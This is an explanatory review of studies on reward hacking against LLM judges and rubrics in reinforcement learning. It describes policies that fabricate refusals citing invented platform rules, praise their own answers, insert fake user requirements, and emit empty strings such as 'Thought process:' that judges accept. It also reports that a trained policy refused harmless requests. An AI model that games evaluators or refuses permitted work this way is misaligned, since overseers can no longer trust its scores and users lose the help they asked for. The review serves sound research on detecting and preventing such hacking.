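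### Longer answers that other judges liked less

For the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

| Quality (1–7, judged without the rubric) | Starting model | Trained policy |
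|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are the likely reason. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults. Rubric writers can easily create this imbalance because they can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it might mislead or ramble. Under such a rubric, an extra paragraph can earn points for one relevant fact without losing any for two irrelevant ones.

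The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of rubric weight it earned for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share for safety disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Its score for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers present the link between the rubrics and these changes as a correlation, since they didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

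This result is less clear-cut than it looks from the percentages. The judges without rubrics were still given the five qualities in the table and told to mark down an answer that covers many items but gets several wrong. The scale for factual correctness counted false claims, so an answer three times as long would score lower even if each claim were just as reliable. That may be roughly what happened. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient who reads the longer answer still sees more errors, but the policy's individual claims hadn't necessarily become less reliable.

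The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained policy wrote shorter answers. Its overall score without a rubric was 4.41, against 4.64 for the starting model, and the panel preferred the starting model in 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

### Judge errors and rubric errors

GPT-4o-mini misapplies the rubric when it gives credit for an explanation that the answer doesn't contain. A stronger judge fixes this kind of error, and an engineer can find such errors by having better judges apply the same rubric. A stronger judge doesn't fix a gap in the rubric itself. If the rubric doesn't mention length, a bloated answer can earn full marks even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. To find such gaps, someone has to look at the answers without the rubric.

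The two kinds of error add up. In medicine, overall quality judged without a rubric fell by 2.26 points in training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Much of the decline in the weak-judge runs therefore seems to come from the judge, but some decline remained with the strong judge.

Mentioning a quality in the rubric may not protect it either. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts of the rubric score systematically fell while the total rose. A policy can give up points on a lightly weighted criterion if doing so earns more on others.

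### Can three frontier models stand in for the truth?

All of these findings depend on the panel, which Mahmoud and colleagues checked against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and how well it identifies failures. A perfect score is 100.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
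| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel models | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| All three panel models together | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so the expert labels give no strong reason to side with the panel when it unanimously rejects something the judge credited. The researchers call their exploitation rates a lower bound, but some of the 15% to 28% in the strong-judge runs could be the panel's mistakes. This concern applies less to the weak judge, which agreed with the experts less often and whose exploitation rate rose steeply.

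Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of judge errors, cites a finding that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent votes, so three models can easily be wrong together. Also, the expert check used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained to score well with the judges in this experiment.

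An imperfect panel can still detect a change. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make this argument for their own experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the results. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. If Claude were simply too strict, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't start to fall. This is a good argument against a constant bias, but it doesn't rule out a bias that depends on style, since a judge that marks down long answers would also give falling scores as the answers grew. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their stronger judge's errors could change with the policy.

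The evidence that weak judges cause real harm is fairly strong because it comes from different panels, graders and policies. The evidence that training with a strong judge made answers worse overall is weaker, because it depends on one set of instructions to the panel and no doctors compared the two models' answers.

### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target, so one response is to keep changing the rubric. Yang and colleagues did this by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps GRPO's comparisons fair. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average score from the stronger judge was up to 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% when training used the full rubric. The change slowed the decline in scores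 but didn't stop it. With half the criteria ignored, the science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Randomly ignoring criteria also can't add any that are missing from the original rubric.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, let a language model write new criteria during training. Their policy is an agent, an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. At each step:

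1. The agent makes several attempts at a question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the attempts, including what the searches returned, and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information that one attempt found. Others penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the attempts.
4. The system discards criteria on which all attempts score the same and keeps those that vary most.

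Compared with rubrics fixed at the start, this raised the average score across the test sets by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. The starting rubrics also mattered. In a separate comparison, rubrics written after a web search led to an average score of 56.7, against 55.6 for rubrics written from the model's memory and 54.8 for one general rubric. Replacing the GPT models with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, both to write the criteria and to judge the attempts, lowered the score after 1,000 steps only from 59.6 to 58.3.

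These tests also score long reports with rubrics, so they could miss a quality that rubrics tend to omit. Somewhat reassuringly, the agent also improved by 3.3 points on short factual questions, which were not used in its reinforcement learning.

Fan and Yoon revise the wording and weights of existing criteria instead. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a new wording only if it keeps the original meaning and brings the judge closer to a reference panel on held-out answers. The judge also checks separately that the required content is present and supported, and the lowest of its three scores counts.

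With Qwen3-4B, this raised the score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 10.56 with ordinary GRPO to 13.02. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with fixed answers, rose from 72.4% to 78.4%. But a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation reached 13.28 on HealthBench and 76.6% on PubMedQA without any revision. On two other models, revision scored slightly higher than that version on both tests. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is hard to say how much the revisions themselves contributed.

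Training a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on the final, revised rubric raised its score only slightly, from 8.83 to 9.04. Fan and Yoon suggest that the order of revisions matters, because each one addresses mistakes the policy is making at the time. If so, developers can't simply reuse a finished rubric for the next model.

Other researchers work on the rubrics before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty ones. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) first collect evidence on a topic, then use it to write the question and its rubric together, so that the rubric's requirements match the question's exactly. Their 8-billion-parameter research agent performed about as well as DR Tulu's with roughly one-thirteenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and its rubrics stayed fixed throughout training.

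## Reasoning judges and the fabricated refusals that fooled them

A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring usually gives more accurate verdicts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University tested whether such a judge is also safer to train against. They used general requests, such as for essays or advice, where no program can check the answer.

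### Judges that imitate a larger judge

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, which was also the stronger training judge in the medical experiments. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, reasoning at length before each score. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its scores. They then practised with GRPO, earning

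$$r = 1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

where *s* is gpt-oss-120b's score and *ŝ* is the judge's. A judge that gave 7 where gpt-oss-120b gave 9 earned about 0.95, and an unusable output earned −1. This practice mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%.

Three small policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, were trained against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. A full run took about 120 hours, with 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for a reasoning judge. Gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 new requests but gave no rewards during training.

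Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

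With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Going by these scores alone, reasoning seemed to have solved the problem.

### The refusal that scored 9

One request asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. After 1,100 steps against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the Llama policy responded like this:

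1. It refused to write any text, citing "platform policy", and offered help with research or study tips instead.
2. It printed a line marking the end of the response.
3. It added a note praising the response for refusing correctly, giving a clear reason and offering alternatives.
4. It quoted a policy that banned essays of 350 words or any other length, as well as questions about which habits to change.
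5. It repeated many times that the request broke this policy.

Gpt-oss-120b treated the rule as real, although the policy had invented it. In its reasoning, it judged the refusal correct, found "no adversarial content" and settled on a score of 9. The researchers read 100 of the trained policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

Liu and colleagues had expected such attempts, because policies in their preliminary experiments had tried to manipulate the judge. They therefore marked where the answer began and ended in the judge's instructions, and told it to give a very low rating to any answer written to get a high score. They later rewrote the instructions several times to target the fake refusals, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect them. Such a warning only helps if the judge can detect the manipulation, and a polite refusal that cites a rule closely resembles behavior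 that developers deliberately teach.

Counting refusals of harmless requests would have exposed this policy quickly. A rule-based check like this can also be part of the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, reports reward hacking through self-praise and bases a fraction of the reward on a rule-based check.

### Why a second judge agreed

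The Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, where the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash, it scored 89.6%, just behind o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the hard prompts, which include programming and maths problems, it scored 39.1% against o3-mini. The two Qwen policies did less well, which the researchers attribute to their different starting models.

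GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training. It used different instructions, saw different requests and compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Its verdict was still not fully independent of the training judge's, because both had only the request and the policy's text, and an invented rule that fooled one could fool the other. Gpt-oss-120b was even less independent, because the training judge had learned from its reasoning.

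Suppose two judges each pass 10% of bad answers. Only 1% of bad answers will get past both if the judges' mistakes are unrelated, but 10% will if the same answers fool both. Training can then make the policy produce those answers far more often.

### Rubrics, effort and borrowed reasoning

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why the reasoning ones led to such high scores. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

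| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gpt-oss-120b's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoned without imitation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
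| 8B, reasoned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers did not predict the results of training. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it still exploited it. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than a point, yet training with them produced opposite results.

Longer reasoning helped too. The 8B judge in the table wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per verdict. A version that wrote about 200 tokens scored 86.0 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b and produced weaker policies on average. A version that wrote about 43 tokens scored 79.9 and led to more reward hacking.

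The researchers conclude that a judge needs access to the reasoning of the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, to be effective. The fabricated refusals suggest a less reassuring reason why this access helps. A small judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably also picks up its mistakes, so a policy that learns to fool the small judge also learns to fool the large one. When a non-reasoning judge makes different mistakes, gpt-oss-120b can detect that the policy is exploiting them. A rising score from gpt-oss-120b may therefore mean only that both judges share a flaw, although a falling score does reveal a problem.

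### Invented instructions

The team also trained judges to choose the better of two answers. An 8B judge matched gpt-oss-120b's choice 94.8% of the time with reasoning and 90.0% without. During policy training, an answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the rest of its group. The extra comparisons made training roughly six times slower, so the team tried only the Llama policy.

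The policy trained against the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, about level with o3. These scores are adjusted for style, such as length and formatting. Without the adjustment, they were 99.2% and 97.2%.

It did this partly by rewriting the question. In one case, a user asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, then added what looked like a new copy of the user's request, now with requirements for two particular headings, an exact script and the word "done" at the end. The policy then met them all. GPT-4.1 treated these requirements as the user's own and marked down o3-mini's answer for ignoring them.

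For hard prompts, Arena-Hard has the judge write its own answer before comparing the others. That didn't help here, because GPT-4.1 had already read the policy's text. The answer it wrote followed the invented instructions and reproduced the policy's script.

### Errors that judges share

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured shared errors on school maths problems, which have known answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy judged its own answers without seeing the solutions and trained on its preferences. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by stopping the policy from reasoning at length. When the policy could reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time, and its pass rate exceeded its accuracy by only 9 percentage points.

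The wrong answers also persuaded judges that were not used in the training. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, passed 44% of wrong answers before training. After training, it passed 55% in the mildest of three runs and 65% on average. Using the panel itself as the reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers more, from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen judge outside the panel went from accepting 56% to 85%.

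A small calculation shows why panels disappoint. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge independently accepts 80% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 45% of wrong answers. Three such judges would all accept a wrong answer 26% of the time, compared with 9% if each still accepted 45% but plausibility played no role. If the policy learned to make every wrong answer plausible, all three would accept a wrong answer 51% of the time.

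Judges can share false negatives as well. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The two policies trained against a majority vote of five judges refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known before training.

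Adding judges has also helped little in tests of evaluation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with models built specifically for making decisions. The errors remained correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier model.

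Changing the judge's procedure helped much more in Zhou's experiments. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. In a separate test, the training reward came from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. This judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, though the policy's accuracy didn't improve.

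This remedy needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that either matches or doesn't, so it would not work directly for an essay. GPT-4.1's copied script also suggests that it is safer to hide the policy's answer until the judge has finished its own.

### What a stronger judge can and can't fix

A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes that a policy can exploit. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen policies on school maths against judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. Late in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 99% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, and a 7-billion-parameter one accepted 47%. One answer that fooled the larger judge worked out every quantity correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

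Fewer mistakes did not mean a better policy, however. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one still showed no clear gain. Size was also a poor guide to how easily judges from different model families were fooled. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training got a Qwen judge to accept 37% of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, compared with 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

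Reasoning is not always an advantage. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing, using a different training algorithm. Judges that gave only a verdict usually led to better policies than judges that reasoned first, according to the study's reference ratings.

All these policies were small and wrote single answers. An agent's trajectory includes tool results that a judge can check claims against, but it also gives the policy much more room to make false ones. Today's frontier models are also far more capable than the judges used here, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and may well reject an invented usage policy. These experiments don't show whether they would still do so after a policy had trained against them for a thousand steps.

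So there is still a case for training with a stronger judge, but a much weaker one for relying on another judge to confirm the result. Reading a sample of answers exposed the fabricated refusals that both judges had missed. A second model could do some of this checking if its job were to find faults. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and the first replies before the judge decides. A critic could point out, for instance, that the user never mentioned a platform policy.

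### Training judges on the answers that fool them

Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on adversarial outputs to make them more robust. Earlier work tried this, mostly with reward models that return only a number.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to find its own mistakes. The method, REFORM, takes a model that writes good answers and steers it, word by word, towards wording that the reward model scores low. It also steers a model that writes bad answers towards wording that the reward model scores high. REFORM keeps the variants that make the reward model score the bad answer in a pair above the good one, adds them to the training data with the right labels and retrains the reward model.

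This added only about 10% to the data. On average, the new reward model was more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. With 512 test pairs each, these differences could easily be chance. Policies trained with it were as readable as before and somewhat less harmful, according to Gemini. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that REFORM finds every weakness.

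Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, went further and trained a policy to attack the reward model. Provided an answer beats the target model's usual score, the attacker earns

$$R_1-\lambda R_2$$

where *R*₁ is the target's score, *R*₂ is a second reward model's score and λ is usually above 1. The attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the answers it found had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. The NVIDIA team added around 1,000 such answers to the training data as examples of bad answers and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the attack stopped working, and policies could train for three times as many steps without visible reward hacking.

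This method would miss errors that both models share, including being fooled by tricks like the fabricated refusal, because the formula trains the attacker to avoid them. With λ = 2, an answer that scores 2 with the target and −1 with the second model gives the attacker a reward of 4, while an answer that scores 2 with both gives it −2.

A developer can instead collect tricks from failed training runs. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a policy that stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Thought process:", which a 72-billion-parameter judge rewarded. Judges retrained on examples of such empty answers became much harder to fool in this way. Retraining protects against a known trick, but the policy can still learn another.

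The judge can also keep learning throughout training. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the judge learns to distinguish reference answers from the policy's latest ones, and its estimate is the policy's only reward. This method matched or beat training with checkable rewards on arithmetic, code and chemistry tasks, and the researchers identify continued training of the judge as a key ingredient. The method requires a supply of good answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that without such an outside standard, the judge and policy may adapt to each other and settle on a better-hidden form of reward hacking.

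## Which of a judge's errors a model learns to exploit

During reinforcement learning in Gaia2, a simulated smartphone for testing and training agents, one agent learned to put complex code into its tool calls. This led the judge to pass failed attempts until the developers added another check.

*Gaia2*, by Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes an environment with twelve apps, such as email and a calendar. Its verifier compares every action that changes something with a reference solution. It matches fixed details, such as ID numbers, exactly and has a language model judge flexible ones, such as the wording of a message. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those passed by the full verifier were real successes, compared with 53% of those passed by a language model judging alone. The published figures imply that the language model alone passed about a third of the failed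 attempts, and the full verifier less than 1%.

Like the error rates of the computer-use judges, these come from a fixed collection of attempts, so they don't show which failures a policy will learn to produce.

### Random errors and learnable ones

Suppose two judges each pass 5% of failed answers. The first makes its mistakes at random, so nothing the policy writes can make it err more often. The second passes every failed answer that contains the words "verified by calculation", which the policy writes in 5% of its failures before training. An audit at that point would find the same false-positive rate for both judges. But during training the policy can learn to write those words every time, which would raise the second judge's false-positive rate to 100%.

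Random errors weaken the training signal by a predictable amount. The signal is the average gap in reward between successes and failures, as calculated earlier for two computer-use judges:

$$\text{signal}=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of successes that the judge passes, and FPR is the false-positive rate. For the language model judging Gaia2 alone, the signal would be about 0.83 − 0.33 = 0.50, and for the full verifier about 0.95. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero training favours failures. Gupta and Joshi note that the formula is exact only if the algorithm subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

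Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a signal of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%, so the formula is a poor predictor of how much error a particular model can tolerate.

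Learnable errors can do far more damage. In arithmetic experiments described in the survey, Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker. When the checker also rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", the policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it instead rewarded any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit an error that worked only half the time. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), these experiments show that the damage depends on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate.

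### Exposure

A real judge has many learnable errors, and a policy may exploit only one or two of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one comes first. Their starting point is that training can reinforce a trick only if the policy tries it and the judge rewards it. The Columbia University team therefore multiplied the two frequencies to get what they call exposure:

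$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times\text{FPR}$$

Here *N* is the number of answers the policy generates per training step, *p* is the share of the starting policy's answers that use the trick, and FPR is how often the judge accepts that trick. The result is the expected number of times the trick earns a reward per step at the start of training.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. In 0.5% of them it writes only "See above", which the judge accepts 90% of the time. In 2% it writes only "The result follows", which the judge accepts 50% of the time. On average, the judge accepts 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 1.15 "See above" answers and 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56 "The result follows" answers per step. The policy should therefore exploit "The result follows" first, even though an audit of the judge alone would rank "See above" as the worse flaw.

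To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems with whole-number answers. A language model judge compared each answer with a reference and supplied the only reward. The researchers studied 14 kinds of empty answer, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", random characters and fake system notices. They submitted an example of each kind on 471 problems to measure how often each judge accepted it. They then sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of training problems to measure how often the policy wrote such an answer.

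Without intervention, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers were of this kind, far too few for it to learn any of the tricks in 300 steps. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the empty ones. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy. This let them test the same judge, with the same flaws, against three policies that used each trick at different rates.

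### Thirty-six training runs

The team ran 36 main experiments with seven judges. They counted a trick as exploited when the share of test answers that used it and passed despite being wrong rose by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs.

| Prediction based on | First exploited trick named correctly |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
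| How often the policy wrote the trick | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the trick the policy learned to use was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy had written most often.

The false-positive rate alone was still quite good at separating the tricks a policy exploited from those it didn't. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked a random exploited trick above a random unexploited one about 97% of the time, compared with about 94% for the false-positive rate. Exposure is mainly useful for choosing among several tricks that the judge often accepts.

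Exposure also gives a rough idea of when exploitation will start. The starting step was close to 280 divided by the exposure, which would be around step 110 for the invented example "The result follows". Each trick had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time its exploitation started. The model did not start exploiting any trick with an exposure below 1.92 within the 300 steps of a main run.

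### Predictions recorded in advance

Lyu and colleagues then predicted the results of ten further runs before training. In six of these runs, they planted only two tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that one trick was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one run from each of the three pairs.

| Trick | Policy wrote it | Judge accepted it | Exposure | Exploited from |
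|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Claim that theorems prove the answer, without a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | – |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Claim that theorems prove the answer, without a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | – |

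Exposure correctly predicted which trick the model would exploit first in all six runs, and exploitation started within the predicted period each time. The periods were wide, though, such as steps 44 to 153 for the first pair in the table. The researchers also tested the formula on cases they had picked because the exposures were clearly different.

The other four runs repeated earlier ones, with a rule added to block one trick. Exposure predicted which trick the model would exploit next in three of them, while the false-positive rate alone did so in none.

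"Thought process:" overtook "{" later in training. In six of the study's runs, the model exploited a second trick, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once almost every answer in a group uses a trick that passes 69% of the time, a rarer one that passes 86% of the time scores above the group's average, so training favours it. Exposure predicts which trick a model exploits first, but an engineer who blocks only that one may soon face another.

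### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

All 12 main runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. Another 12 runs used easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times in eight. No trick became common in the runs on easy problems, although one had an exposure of 9.4.

GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, which explains most of this. If a trick is the only accepted answer among eight, it gets an advantage of 2.47. If it is one of six accepted among the eight, it gets 0.54. An accepted trick therefore changes the policy much more on a problem that the policy usually fails.

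A rejected trick is also penalized more on an easy problem. Suppose the judge accepts a trick half the time. On a hard problem where the other seven attempts in the group all fail, the trick gets an advantage of 2.47 when it passes and 0 when it doesn't, or about 1.24 on average. On an easy problem where five of the other seven pass, it gets 0.54 when it passes and −1.21 when it doesn't, or about −0.33 on average. Training therefore encourages the trick on the hard problem and discourages it on the easy one.

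At the start of the actual runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. This made GRPO's advantage for an accepted trick about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it would still be about twice as large. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty was not the only difference between them.

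The same reasoning explains the one failed prediction. Exposure had predicted that the fake system notice would prevail, and the judge accepted that trick 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers, so the notice was accepted only slightly more often than average and training hardly reinforced it. Lyu and colleagues tested a score that subtracts this average from a trick's false-positive rate. It was slightly better than exposure at separating exploited tricks from the rest, but it also failed to predict the trick that prevailed in this run.

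An agent has the most left to learn on hard tasks, but a judge's mistakes on those tasks also produce the largest advantages.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

A common response to a poor judge is to fine-tune it for the job. Lyu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to check maths answers.

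| | Original model | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| Accepts "{" | 13% | 63% |
| Accepts "Thought process:" | 37% | 61% |
| Runs on hard problems with exploitation | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fine-tuned judge was better at the job its developers had tested but much worse at rejecting empty answers. Training started from the same policies with both judges, so the difference came from the judges. Three runs per judge is a small sample, but an earlier study by Huang and colleagues found the same ordering.

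Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. xVerify, a judge with only half a billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.6-35B, a newer general model, accepted "{" on 85% of problems but almost never accepted any of the other tricks. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "{" on none. An engineer has to test each judge for these flaws, because neither its size nor its accuracy on ordinary answers reveals them.

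Blocking known tricks gives limited protection. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick with the highest false-positive rate, the policy had been exploiting a different trick and exploited it again. When they blocked the trick the policy had exploited before, it exploited another one, and exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later.

It also matters whether a trick works on every prompt or just one. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested a checker that wrongly accepted one string on every prompt, plus a different string on each prompt. It compared blocking the universal string with blocking all the others. Both patches removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers, so an auditor counting them would rate the patches equally good. After training, true accuracy was 98.7% with the universal string blocked and 90.9% with the others blocked. At three times the learning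 rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The training reward stayed above 97% in every case, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

### Tricks that nobody planted

The Columbia experiments used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, maths questions and tricks that the researchers planted beforehand. In the main runs, the planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, a share no sensible developer would allow. The runs with two tricks are closer to a realistic level of contamination, but they cover only three pairs. The 18 runs with exploitation started from only nine policies.

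A larger obstacle for agents is that exposure can be measured only for tricks someone has already listed. The 14 patterns were known from earlier studies, but nobody would have listed the code strings in Gaia2. Sampling the policy can reveal unfamiliar tricks only if they are common enough. A trick that appears in none of 4,000 samples could still have an exposure of up to about 0.2 in this setup. At that exposure, if exploitation starts after about 300 rewards, the trick would need about 1,500 steps, a realistic length for a training run. It might also fade before then, because the planted tricks became rarer unless the judge accepted them.

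Some unplanted cases fit the general idea. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B model trained on factual questions with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers GPT-4o marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to write with headings, bullet points, bold type and phrases such as "Key context:". Three other models trained in the same project showed nothing unusual, nor did Qwen3-4B with other mixtures of rewards. GPT-4o was presumably just as susceptible to this style in every run, so whether a model learned to exploit it depended on something about the policy and its reward. Nobody measured how often each model wrote in this style before training, so the case is consistent with exposure as the explanation but doesn't test it.

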